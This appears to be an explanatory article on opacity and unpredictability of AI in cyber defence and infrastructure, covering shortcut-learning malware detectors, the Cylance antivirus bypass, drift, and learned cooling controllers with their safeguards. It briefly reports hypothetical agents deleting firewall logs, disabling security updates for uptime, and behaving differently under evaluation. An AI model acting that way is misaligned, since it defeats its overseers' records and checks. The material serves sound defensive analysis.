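# Opacity and unpredictability of AI systems in cyber defence and critical infrastructure

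## What opacity and unpredictability mean in cyber defence and infrastructure

Opacity and unpredictability make artificial intelligence (AI) systems hard to trust with critical work. A system is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot find out why it produced a given output. It is unpredictable when they cannot forecast well enough from its specification and tests how it will behave in use. Both matter in cyber defence, the protection of computers and networks against attack, and in critical infrastructure such as power grids and water plants, where a wrong output can let in an intruder or cut off a public service.

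Infrastructure engineers have long worked with statistical models. Machine learning differs in that an algorithm fits the model to data, rather than programmers writing out the rules. A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning model that generates text in response to a prompt. In an AI agent, a model, often an LLM, chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. Agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, wrote with five partner agencies abroad. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing guidance for the same sectors. Its concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), gives agents that respond to cyber incidents autonomously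 as its first example of what operators may use.

### Sources of opacity

A model can be opaque because it is complex. A neural network, the most common kind of modern machine-learning model, turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic on numbers called weights. A large model has billions of weights, and engineers can print them all and still not have a reason for the output that a person could check.

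A supplier's secrecy also makes a product opaque to the buyer, even where the supplier's own staff understand it well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of the companies that build large general-purpose models, gave them an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The fall is hard to interpret because the index covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time in 2025 and, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out, the scoring criteria changed. The low score in 2025 is firmer evidence of secrecy than the drop. The companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power. Secrecy can also keep a plant operator from knowing about ordinary functions of a product, such as a connection it opens to the outside.

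Missing records are the third source of opacity, and they can affect even simple programs. Investigators cannot reconstruct a decision if nobody stored the input, the software version and the output. MeriTalk's *CISA Offers Guide for Careful Agentic AI Adoption*, a trade-press report on the 2026 guidance for agents, lists unclear or incomplete event records among the risks. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a hypothetical example of an agent that installs software patches and has permission to write almost anywhere. When a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", it does both. The root fault is excessive permission, but investigators would also lack the logs they need to work out what happened.

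These causes of opacity need different remedies. Better logging does not simplify a network with billions of weights, and a contract that requires the supplier to disclose its training data does little for a buyer who kept no record of the system's inputs on the day of the failure.

### Sources of unpredictability

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do. The definition covers errors as well as correct outputs, because it depends on whether people could foresee the outcome when they deployed the system.

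AI systems with the same average accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5%. One system's success depends on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so a simple formula can forecast where each will fail, and an owner can keep the car at home on the wrong days. The failures of two others would take a far more complicated formula to predict, if they follow a pattern at all, so their owner would find it much harder to know when not to drive.

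Random sampling is the most direct cause of unpredictable behaviour. An LLM calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same input can produce different responses. Suppose an LLM that sorts security alerts has a 90% chance of labelling a particular alert "urgent" and a 10% chance of labelling it "ignore". If ten identical alerts arrive, the chance that it labels all ten "urgent" is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Consistency is the degree to which a system gives the same decision when the same case is run again.

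Even with the randomness turned off, a model can be unpredictable because it is sensitive to small changes in its input. A thermostat switches at a known temperature, but a learned model with thousands of inputs has a boundary between outputs whose shape nobody can inspect. A slight change to a file or a sensor reading may therefore change the output unexpectedly. Attackers deliberately search for such changes, and the inputs they construct are called adversarial examples. Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when inputs are changed, faulty or hostile.

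Unfamiliar conditions produce another kind of error. Every system has, or should have, an operating domain, the stated range of conditions for which engineers have tested and approved it. A model fitted to three ordinary years of electricity demand may be used during a heatwave when two transmission lines are out of service, and its tests then provide little evidence about the quality of its output. Sheh and Stanley use the phrase "verified regions of validity" for much the same idea, and describe plant-monitoring systems that operators watch for environmental changes outside those regions.

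Drift is a model's loss of accuracy over time as the data or the process moves away from what the model was trained on. For example, when a water utility replaces a pump, the normal vibration pattern changes, and a fault detector trained on the old pump becomes less accurate. Unlike a sudden change such as a heatwave, drift may never produce a day when the readings look strange, so operators can miss it unless they keep measuring accuracy.

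A fifth cause is that errors compound over long chains of agent actions. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and go uncorrected, it completes a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Real agents can do better or worse than this because they correct some mistakes and build on others. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may combine tools in sequences that nobody anticipated and so turn minor errors into major ones. It also gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might carry out each action competently but pursue the goal in a harmful way, by disabling security updates because they require reboots.

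### Why the two properties are independent

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study of military AI for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, treats predictability and understandability as separate requirements.

A neural network can be opaque and still perfectly predictable. For example, suppose a network with fixed weights and no sampling classifies the positions of 20 valves, each open or shut, as "safe" or "unsafe". It has 2^20 (1,048,576) possible inputs, so engineers can run every one and record the outputs in a table. They then know exactly what the network will do in any situation, but they may still have no idea why valve 7 matters only when valve 12 is shut.

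Suppose a security team rolls a ten-sided die for each alert and sends the alert to a second analyst whenever the die shows a one. The rule is easy to understand, but nobody can predict whether the next alert will get a second look. Over 1,000 alerts, though, usually between about 80 and 120 will. Whether a system is predictable therefore depends on whether one needs to forecast a single case or the long-run rate. The long-run rate is enough for a manager planning staffing, but perhaps not for the person responsible for the one alert that mattered.

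In practice, opacity often makes unpredictability worse. The owner of an opaque model can't use an understanding of its mechanism to reason about untested conditions, and so has to rely on test results. Exhaustive testing worked for 20 valves, but there are 256^1,000 possible 1,000-byte files, which is far too many to test.

### Where AI sits in a plant

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes. It includes systems for industrial control, building management and fire control. Information technology (IT) handles an organisation's data and business processes. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools used to monitor an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. It may cover IT, OT or both.

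The widely accepted Purdue model arranges these systems in levels, from the physical process at level 0 to the business network at level 5. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which matches AI uses to these levels.

| Purdue level | What it contains | AI uses in the agencies' table |
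|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplies data for training models and for spotting large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers) and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Control systems and operator screens for one process or line | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
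| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management systems and historians (stores of past readings) | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Business IT, analysis of OT data, defence of IT and OT | LLMs and agents for business workflows; anomaly and threat detection across IT and OT data |

Predictive models thus belong mostly to levels 0 to 3, and LLMs to levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The table includes both established and potential uses, so it does not show how many plants use each kind of AI. The levels are also not firmly separated. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. A security agent on the business network can also disturb a physical process if it has permission to block a controller's traffic.

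### Advice, approval and independent action

The damage a wrong output can do depends heavily on the system's authority. Suppose a detector flags an engineer's workstation as possibly compromised. An advisory system ranks the alert and recommends disconnecting the machine. A system that needs approval prepares the disconnection and waits for an analyst to confirm it. An autonomous system disconnects the workstation, and the analyst reads about it afterwards.

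Engineers have long graded automation in this way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels based on the user's role. At the first level, the user is an operator who directs the work; at the second, a collaborator who shares it; at the third, a consultant who gives feedback while the agent leads; at the fourth, an approver whom the agent asks only in specified risky situations; and at the fifth, an observer who can do little more than monitor. The fourth level deserves care in a contract or safety case, because the agent acts without approval in any situation that nobody thought to specify as risky.

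Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. An operator can require even a highly capable agent to ask before each action, or let a crude one run unattended. An agent's authority is therefore one of the few things an operator can set without understanding the model. However, approval protects the plant only if the approver can tell a bad proposal from a good one, and an opaque system gives the approver little basis for that judgement. CISA also warns that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

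### How engineers justify trust in a component

Engineers usually justify trust in a critical component by listing its failure modes, the distinct ways it can fail. They then estimate how often each failure occurs and design the plant so that the effects stay tolerable. A pressure-relief valve has only a few failure modes. It can stick shut, open too early or leak. Engineers estimate the rates from tests and service records of many identical valves, and they add a second valve or an automatic shutdown to cover the worst case. Risk depends on both the probability of a failure and the severity of its consequences, so a rare failure with terrible effects may deserve more money than a common but minor one.

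Opacity makes it hard to identify an AI system's failure modes, because nobody can read them off a network's weights as an engineer reads them off the drawing of a valve. Unpredictability also makes this hard, and Taddeo and colleagues conclude that it is not possible to account for every source of error in an AI system. They argue that even a system with no detectable design fault may produce outcomes that are formally correct but unwanted and impossible to foresee at deployment. The list of failure modes has no obvious end for an agent that can combine dozens of tools.

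An error rate measured in a test applies to the conditions of that test, and drift or unfamiliar conditions can invalidate it. Random sampling of outputs is less of a problem, because repeated runs can measure its effect. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that LLM agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, in which case the measured rate would not apply in ordinary use. Interpreting even an accurate rate requires knowing how often real attacks or faults occur. For example, a detector might flag 99% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless events. If a network has a million events a day and ten are attacks, analysts receive about 1,000 false alarms and ten true ones, so roughly one alarm in a hundred is real.

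Opacity and unpredictability weaken containment least, because much of it does not require anyone to understand the model. Engineers can add a guard, a simple and separately verified component that checks the model's proposed actions and blocks any that break a stated limit. They can also keep a fallback, which is conventional automation or a manual procedure that takes over when the AI system is stopped or overruled. Opacity is still a problem at this stage, since CISA links a lack of explainability to longer recovery and harder troubleshooting. Redundancy can also be undermined by common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate systems fail for one shared reason. For example, two detectors from different vendors may use the same underlying model and miss the same attack.

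A guard also needs an explicit limit to enforce. For a controller, this is often easy to specify, such as a maximum pressure that must not be exceeded whatever the model proposes. A malware detector has no comparable limit, because the verdict "this file is harmless" looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

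## Malware and intrusion detectors that learned the wrong signal

A malware detector has no explicit limit that a guard could enforce, so its owner depends heavily on what the model learned in training. Developers usually train a detector on labelled examples, such as files marked "malicious" or "benign", and hold some back for testing. A high test score shows that the model found a pattern that separates the two labels in that collection, but the pattern may have nothing to do with attacks.

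*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset in which a large share of the attacks come from one region of the network. A detector could score well by learning that region's addresses, a mistake researchers call shortcut learning. Testing it on held-out examples from the same dataset would not expose the mistake, because those examples contain the same coincidence. This makes the detector unpredictable, since its test score does not show how well it will detect attacks from elsewhere.

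The studies below use a few standard measures. Recall is the share of real attacks that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its alerts that are real. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and runs from 0 to 1. A detector that flags every attack but raises one false alarm for each real one has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 score of about 0.67.

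### How Trustee copies an opaque model into a readable one

In 2022, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, in *AI/ML for Network Security*, introduced Trustee, a method for finding shortcuts in models that nobody can read directly. It builds a decision tree that imitates the opaque model. A decision tree is a flow chart of simple questions about the input, such as whether the largest packet exceeds a certain size, and each path through it ends in a verdict. Trustee needs only the training data and the ability to run the model on it. The procedure has six steps:

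1. Run the opaque model on its training data and record its verdict on each case. These verdicts replace the original labels, because the aim is to copy the model, mistakes included.
2. Draw a random sample of the cases (30% is the suggested starting point) and split it into a training part and a test part.
3. Fit a decision tree to the training part, then find the test cases on which the tree and the model disagree.
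4. Add those cases, with the model's verdicts, to the pool, so that later trees meet more of the cases that earlier trees got wrong. Repeat from step 2 about 50 times and keep the tree that matches the model best.
5. Prune that tree to the few branches that handle the most cases, so that a person can read it.
6. Repeat the whole procedure about ten times and choose the tree that agrees most often with the others.

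Fidelity measures how well the tree matches the model. For a detector, Trustee calculates it as an F1 score, treating the model's verdicts as the correct answers. Accuracy instead compares verdicts with the truth. If a model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 files, a tree that gives the same verdict as the model on every file has perfect fidelity but is only 90% accurate.

Pruning makes the tree easier to read but somewhat less faithful to the model. The unpruned tree for one model that Jacobs and colleagues examined had 899 nodes, far too many for anyone to follow. The sixth step guards against an unlucky sample. When the researchers ran the method 50 times without this step, most of the trees largely agreed, but a few had a mean agreement of only about 80%. Even when the tree is stable and readable, a network specialist still has to judge whether the model is sound by deciding whether the tree's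 questions make sense as signs of an attack.

### What the re-examined detectors had learned

Jacobs and colleagues reproduced published models from their public code and data, extracted decision trees from them, and retested the models under changed conditions. These are the F1 scores for three of the models.

| Model | Original conditions | Changed conditions | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
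| Neural network that recognises VPN traffic | Public recordings | First 128 bytes of input altered | 0.955 | 0.398 |
| Random forest that recognises Heartbleed attacks | Public recordings | 1,000 newly generated attacks | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| nPrintML, an intrusion detector | Public recordings | Live university traffic | 0.999 | 0.282 |

The neural network distinguished traffic in a virtual private network (VPN), which carries data through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. It took 784 bytes of each session as input. A decision tree extracted from the network used only three of those bytes and still matched all of the network's classifications. The network had learned to recognise a difference in file format. All the non-VPN recordings began with an Ethernet header, which holds the addresses of devices on a local network, while about 90% of the VPN recordings had none, so the same byte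 position held different kinds of information in the two groups. Byte 49, for example, was usually a protocol number of 6 or 17 in the VPN recordings but part of a device's address in the others, so a value of 17 or less nearly always indicated VPN traffic.

Altering those three bytes did not change the score, because the network could use other bytes with the same misalignment. The score fell only when the researchers altered longer stretches. That drop is weaker evidence than the mismatched headers, which anyone can check in the public files, because altering bytes can produce unnatural inputs that even a sound model would score wrongly.

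In a Heartbleed attack, someone sends a server a message that claims to be longer than it is, and a vulnerable server replies with whatever is in its memory. The detector was a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its training data, the widely used CIC-IDS-2017 collection, covered 13 kinds of attack but included very little Heartbleed. One test set held about 680,000 examples of a flooding attack and only three of Heartbleed. Trustee's tree identified Heartbleed by the size of the server's largest reply. When the researchers removed that feature, the timing of the replies worked almost as well, because the attacker's connection in the recordings stayed open between messages. They then used the same attack tool to generate 1,000 new attacks in which the connection closed normally, and the forest missed all of them.

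These two models also show a limit of fidelity, which measures a tree's agreement with a model on a particular dataset. The VPN tree matched the network perfectly on ordinary recordings, yet it wrongly implied that changing three bytes would reverse the network's classification of every VPN session. The new Heartbleed attacks drew replies about as large as the old ones did, so the Heartbleed tree's test of reply size would have caught them, but the forest missed them. A tree with high fidelity can still be a poor guide to what the model will do on other data, which is what an operator most needs to know.

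nPrintML treats every bit of a packet's headers as a separate feature, which gives it 4,480 features for each connection. Its tree relied mainly on the "time to live", a number that the sending computer writes on a packet and that each router along the way reduces by one. Linux starts it at 64 and Windows at 128. In CIC-IDS-2017, the attacks came from machines outside the network and the harmless traffic from machines inside it, so this number was a good clue to the sender. Jacobs and colleagues removed it and other prominent features, and retrained the model until only one header field was left. The F1 score was still 0.990. With thousands of features and so little variety in the recordings, the model could nearly always find another coincidence.

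The researchers tested nPrintML on about 12 hours of real traffic recorded at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Their sample had 1,344 denial-of-service connections (attempts to overwhelm a service), 1,366 port scans (searches for services that an attacker might reach) and 1,337 harmless connections. The model recognised none of the denial-of-service attempts and about 14% of the scans. Most scans in its training data consisted of a single packet, so it had learned to treat a missing second packet as the sign of a scan. Most scans on the campus network had a second packet. The labels came from Suricata, a conventional intrusion detection program, and will include some errors, but those are unlikely to explain so large a drop in performance.

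The study covered seven models, including one for video streaming, and found signs of a comparable weakness in each, although it classed three of the weaknesses as only likely or potential. Jacobs and colleagues warn that seven models with public code and data cannot represent the whole field. They also point out that one confirmed shortcut is enough to show that a model is untrustworthy, but that a model isn't necessarily trustworthy just because its tree shows none.

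### How common the faults were

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 machine-learning papers from the four leading security conferences over the previous ten years, checking each for ten common faults. Two reviewers assessed every paper, and a third helped to resolve disagreements. All 30 papers had at least three of the faults. In 90% of them, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem, and in 73% the training made at least some use of information that would not be available in practice, such as samples from the future.

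The reviewers found clear shortcuts in only 20% of the papers. The real share may be higher, because they often couldn't tell whether there were shortcuts if a paper didn't try to explain its model's decisions. The reviewers contacted 135 of the papers' writers. All 49 who replied agreed that their paper might have at least one fault, and their agreement with the specific findings averaged 63%.

One of the team's experiments shows how the way researchers assemble a dataset can create a shortcut. The team trained detectors for Android malware on 10,000 harmless apps from the Google Play store and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, then replaced those malicious apps with 1,000 others from Google Play. Recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6% for a detector using the features of DREBIN, a well-known Android system, and from 88.3% to 73.4% with features from another system, OPSEQS. The web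 address of Google Play was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app in the first dataset, so the detector had partly learned which store an app came from. DREBIN's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten out of every eleven apps were harmless and the detector still classified nearly all of those correctly.

The models in that experiment were linear, meaning they add up a weight for each feature, and the researchers could read the weights. The shortcut therefore came from the data rather than from opacity, but opacity affects how long such a fault stays hidden. A developer who can list a model's strongest features may notice a shop's web address among them in minutes. With a deep neural network, the developer has to search for the fault using a tool such as Trustee or a feature-attribution method, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to an output.

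A simple comparison model can also expose a weak test, even though it doesn't explain how the more complex detector makes its decisions. Kitsune, an intrusion detector built from a set of neural networks, calculates 115 features for every packet. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that only counts packets in a ten-second window and raises an alarm when the count is unusual. On recordings of an infection by Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices, Kitsune detected 88.2% of the malicious packets at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The counting rule detected 99.6%. The infection caused an obvious jump in traffic, and all the harmless activity seemed to stop when it began. The researchers do not claim that their rule would catch Mirai in a real network, but they argue that such an easy test cannot justify Kitsune's extra complexity.

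### The Cylance antivirus model

Hidden biases have also affected a commercial product. In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it had reverse-engineered Cylance's antivirus engine, which used a neural network to judge whether programs were malicious. The engine was biased towards files associated with a popular video game. Skylight modified 384 malicious files to exploit this bias, and the engine misjudged more than 83% of them as harmless, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance’s AI-Based Antivirus*. In many cases the score rose from −900 (clearly malicious) to 900 (harmless). SC Media reported that the engine also missed all ten leading malware programs of May 2019.

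Skylight reported a success rate of about 85% for the bypass, while Cylance's own tests found 50%, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from the CERT Coordination Center, a vulnerability-reporting centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

The bias seems to have begun as a deliberate fix for one kind of error that then created another, whereas the flaws in the academic datasets were accidental. SC Media attributes it to Cylance's programmers, who had put certain files from the game on a list of trusted programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms. The CERT Coordination Center likewise mentions unusual design choices that let the model treat some programs as trusted. Customers had no practical way to discover the bias because the supplier kept the model's workings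 secret, and Skylight had to take the engine apart to find it.

Skylight published its finding without giving Cylance time to investigate, and Cylance first told SecurityWeek that it was checking whether the bypass was real or the researchers had misconfigured the product. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, then confirmed the weakness but denied that it was a "universal bypass", saying it affected only one of several protective components, and only in certain circumstances. BlackBerry added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It also described machine-learning models as "living models" that need periodic retraining.

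It is less clear whether the repair went far enough. Cylance told CERT Coordination Center that it had fully remedied the vulnerability. The centre expected the patch to stop the particular technique that Skylight had used, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for others. It based this judgement on attacks against image-recognition models, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would make such attacks harder. In September 2019, BlackBerry announced that SE Labs, an independent testing organisation, had modified samples of common malware with Skylight's technique and others, and that the updated product had detected every variation. This is evidence that the repair worked, but it doesn't rule out the centre's concern, because SE Labs ran the test at the company's request and the announcement doesn't give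 the number of files.

Skylight and the centre both recommended combining machine learning with older methods such as signatures, which are recorded characteristics of known malware. Malware that exploits a hidden bias in the model may still match a signature. The combination works only if the older method can override a "harmless" result from the model.

### Drift in recent tests

The shortcut findings above date from 2019 to 2022, so they do not measure the products on sale in 2026. Research from 2025 and 2026 has tested detectors for drift. Drift can affect even a model that learned a genuine sign of attack, because malware and legitimate software both change over time.

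*DRMD* (2025), which proposes a detector designed to cope with drift, sets out three conditions for a fair test. All the training samples must be older than the test samples, all the samples in a given test must come from the same period, and the proportion of malware must match the real world. Randomly splitting several years' files into training and test sets breaks the first condition, because the model trains on some of the new malware that should appear only in the test. According to *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026), an earlier study called TESSERACT showed that errors in timing and in the proportion of malware had inflated the published results of Android detectors.

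Malware detectors perform substantially worse when tested on samples newer than their training data. *Moirae* (2026) evaluated Android detectors trained on samples from 2011 to 2016. The accuracy of one, CL-Malware, fell from 92.46% on samples from 2017 to 61.50% on samples from 2021. The F1 score of another, DroidEvolver, fell from 91.71% to 60.23%. *MARD* (2026) also tested CL-Malware, which updates itself using labels for selected new samples, and measured 71.43% for 2021. The ten-point gap between the two CL-Malware results for 2021 suggests that the test set-up affects the result considerably. Both papers also promote a rival system, so the evidence that performance declines is stronger than the evidence for how much it declines.

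The rival systems seem to age better. Moirae trains on no malware samples of its own and kept its accuracy between about 87% and 92% over the five years. Its recall still dropped to about 77% in 2021, because it monitors apps as they run and some malicious behaviour did not start while it was monitoring. Also, if a general-purpose model inside such a system learned from text written after 2021, its training data may have included descriptions of the test malware, which would break the rule that training data must predate test data.

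The performance of Windows detectors fell less in a test on newer files. *AsmRAG* (2026), which also proposes a new detector, divided malware and harmless files first seen between June 2023 and December 2024 into four groups by date. The F1 score of a detector based on EMBER, a standard set of features for Windows programs, fell with each newer group, from 0.948 on the oldest to 0.905 on the newest. The new system's score fell from 0.968 to 0.951.

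*DRMD* summarises a series like this in one number, the area under time. For a performance score P measured in N consecutive periods, the formula is:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × the sum of [P(k) + P(k + 1)]/2, for k from 1 to N − 1

The EMBER figures average (0.942 + 0.929 + 0.9135)/3, or about 0.928. A detector that keeps performing well over time gets a higher average, but the average does not show whether its scores are rising or falling. A detector with a steady score of 0.928 would get the same result, and an operator deciding when to retrain would want to know whether the installed detector was steady or declining.

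The loss can also be sudden. *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android samples for studying drift, tested four standard kinds of model on samples from 2016 through 2025 and found a sharp drop between 2016 and 2017. On another Android dataset, the changes from year to year were modest. An operator who extrapolated from a few stable years could therefore be badly wrong about the next one. Detectors of malicious domain names have a similar problem. Some malware generates large numbers of internet domain names through which to contact the attackers who control it, and defenders use models to recognise those names. *DRIFT* (2026) trained three such detectors on data from one year and tested them on later years up to 2025. All three missed a much larger share of the malicious names as the gap between training and test years widened.

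Frequent retraining helps only if someone supplies reliable labels for new samples, and CL-Malware's results show that updates don't always keep pace. Detectors can also withhold a verdict when their confidence is low, as Transcend and Transcendent do, according to *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*. This reduces errors on unfamiliar files but leaves analysts more cases to judge.

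### Why most alerts can be false

A detector can learn a genuine sign of attack, avoid drift and still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose a network has 10 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that flags 99% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless events will produce 99 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision, the share of alerts that are true, will be about 1%.

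If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, the day's alerts will take about 840 hours, or 105 eight-hour shifts. The same detector would look excellent on a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless events, because about 99.9% of its alerts would be real.

Accuracy is even more misleading here. The detector makes about 10,001 errors in 10 million events, so it is 99.9% accurate. A program that never raised an alert would make only 100 errors and be 99.999% accurate.

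Catching more attacks barely changes the share of alerts that are real. Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, about 99% of its alerts would still be false. To make half of them real, its developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 1,000 harmless events to about one in 100,000. Arp and colleagues found that 10% of the papers they reviewed did not account for this effect when interpreting results, and 77% of the paper authors who answered their survey agreed that this mistake was common in security research. They recommend reporting precision and recall, and discussing false alarms relative to the number of harmless events, so that readers can judge the workload.

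A second detector can reduce that workload if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it has the same error rates and examines only the events the first detector flagged, it would flag about 98 real attacks and 10 false alarms, so around 91% of its alerts would be real. Common-cause failure would reduce this benefit, because two detectors that learned the same shortcut from the same public dataset would raise many of the same false alarms.

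## Learned controllers for power grids and cooling plants

A learned controller changes the plant directly, whereas a detector's errors affect it only when someone acts on them. Each change the controller makes also affects the readings it receives a few minutes later. In 2018, Google let a learned controller run the cooling in several of its data centres. The best-known tests of learned controllers for electricity grids use simulated networks. Cooling plants and grids both have physical limits, such as a maximum temperature or line current, that a safeguard can enforce.

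### How a reinforcement-learning controller works

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. BCOOLER, a controller for the cooling plants of large buildings, is a well-documented example. DeepMind and Google tested it with Trane Technologies, a provider of building management systems. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, define its parts as follows:

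- The state is a list of 50 sensor readings, such as temperatures and water flow rates, which the system records every five minutes.
- The action is a set of 12 settings, such as the number of pumps to run and the water temperature each chiller should aim for. Engineers call a target value of this kind a setpoint.
- The reward is the energy the plant used in those five minutes, with a minus sign, so that lower consumption earns a higher reward.
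- The policy is the rule that selects an action for each state.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of γ^t × r(t) over all steps t, where r(t) is the reward at step t and γ is a number from 0 to 1. A γ below 1 gives later rewards less weight. BCOOLER simplifies this by setting γ to 1 and looking only 15 minutes ahead.

Ten neural networks forecast what each possible action would do to energy use and to the readings that must stay within limits. The average of their forecasts, μ, serves as the prediction, and their standard deviation, σ, measures how far they disagree. At each step, the software does the following:

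1. Generate up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that respect the fixed limits on the settings themselves.
2. Discard any combination that the networks expect to break a limit on a reading. For an upper limit, this means any combination for which μ + σ is too high.
3. Choose the remaining combination with the lowest μ + σ for energy. In 5% of steps, choose at random instead, favouring combinations that look promising but uncertain, to collect new data.

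Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F (7.2°C). An action with a forecast of 44.2°F and a standard deviation of 0.5°F passes, because the sum is 44.7°F. With a standard deviation of 1°F, the sum is 45.2°F, and the software discards the action. This check helps only where the networks disagree. All ten learn from the same records, so a gap in those records can cause the same error in all of them, which is a common-cause failure.

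This design makes the controller harder to predict from tests. The controller takes exploratory actions in about 14 of the day's 288 steps, and the team retrained it every day, so a test result applied to a model that would be replaced within a day.

A good average can also hide poor performance in rare states. A year has 105,120 five-minute steps, and a two-hour emergency takes up 24 of them. Suppose a controller uses 10% less energy than the conventional rules all year, except in those two hours, when it uses twice as much. If the conventional rules use the same energy in every step, the average saving is still about 9.97%. Overheated equipment would not affect the reward, which measures only energy. Rare states are also scarce in the training data. A month of BCOOLER's records contained about 10,000 examples, which would probably not include a condition that occurs once a year.

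### Google's data-centre cooling controller

Google began in 2016 with an advisory system that recommended settings for data-centre staff to accept or reject. It cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so Google and DeepMind built a version that applies settings directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that this version cut the energy used per unit of cooling by 12% at launch and by around 30% nine months later.

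Those percentages compare the controller with the plants' own past performance. Weather, workload and equipment change over time, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a trial that runs both methods over the same period. Gamble and Gao also confined the controller to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety.

It is debatable whether the data-centre controller used RL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as RL unless a public primary source rules out predictive control, in which software forecasts the effect of each option and picks the best. Luo and colleagues, who include DeepMind and Google staff, describe BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. The distinction matters little for safety, because either kind of controller will choose badly if its forecasts are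 wrong.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The right-hand column below is an inference from the design.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimate | Removes actions in which the controller has low confidence | Low confidence wherever the forecasts are wrong |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action in the cloud against the operators' limits, then again on site against the local system's own limits | Suitable limits and correct readings |
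| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software in contact with the plant | Quick detection of a lost connection |
| Continuous monitoring | Looks for breaches of the safety limits | Correct readings |
| Automatic failover | Puts the system into a neutral state after a breach | A neutral state that is safe in the current weather and load |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover | Enough time for a gradual change |
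| Backup rules | Run the plant conventionally when AI control ends | Rules that still suit the equipment |
| Human override | Lets staff end AI control at any time | Someone who notices the problem in time |

Of the eight safeguards, only the uncertainty estimate relies on the learned model to assess its own output. The on-site check is the closest to a guard, because the local control system applies its own limits whatever the cloud software recommends. Gamble and Gao describe the system as safe and dependable, but they do not report how often any of the safeguards intervened. The public evidence is therefore stronger for the energy savings than for the safety claim.

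### Trials in two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues made a fairer comparison when they tested BCOOLER at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, control alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's conventional rules. They left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the complex. Engineers had tuned the conventional rules for the trial, so the savings over an ordinary plant might be larger.

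The savings were smallest in hot weather and at high load. Luo and colleagues suggest that the controller has fewer options when equipment runs near full capacity. A cooling failure would also do the most damage in these conditions, and three months provide few examples of extreme heat or load.

An early version of the model had a fault similar to the shortcuts that malware detectors learn. The conventional rules had used many of the same settings every day, so the historical records contained little evidence of what other settings would do. The networks learned to forecast energy use from the weather and load alone. Their forecasts were accurate on those records but useless for choosing an action, because they hardly changed when the researchers varied the proposed action.

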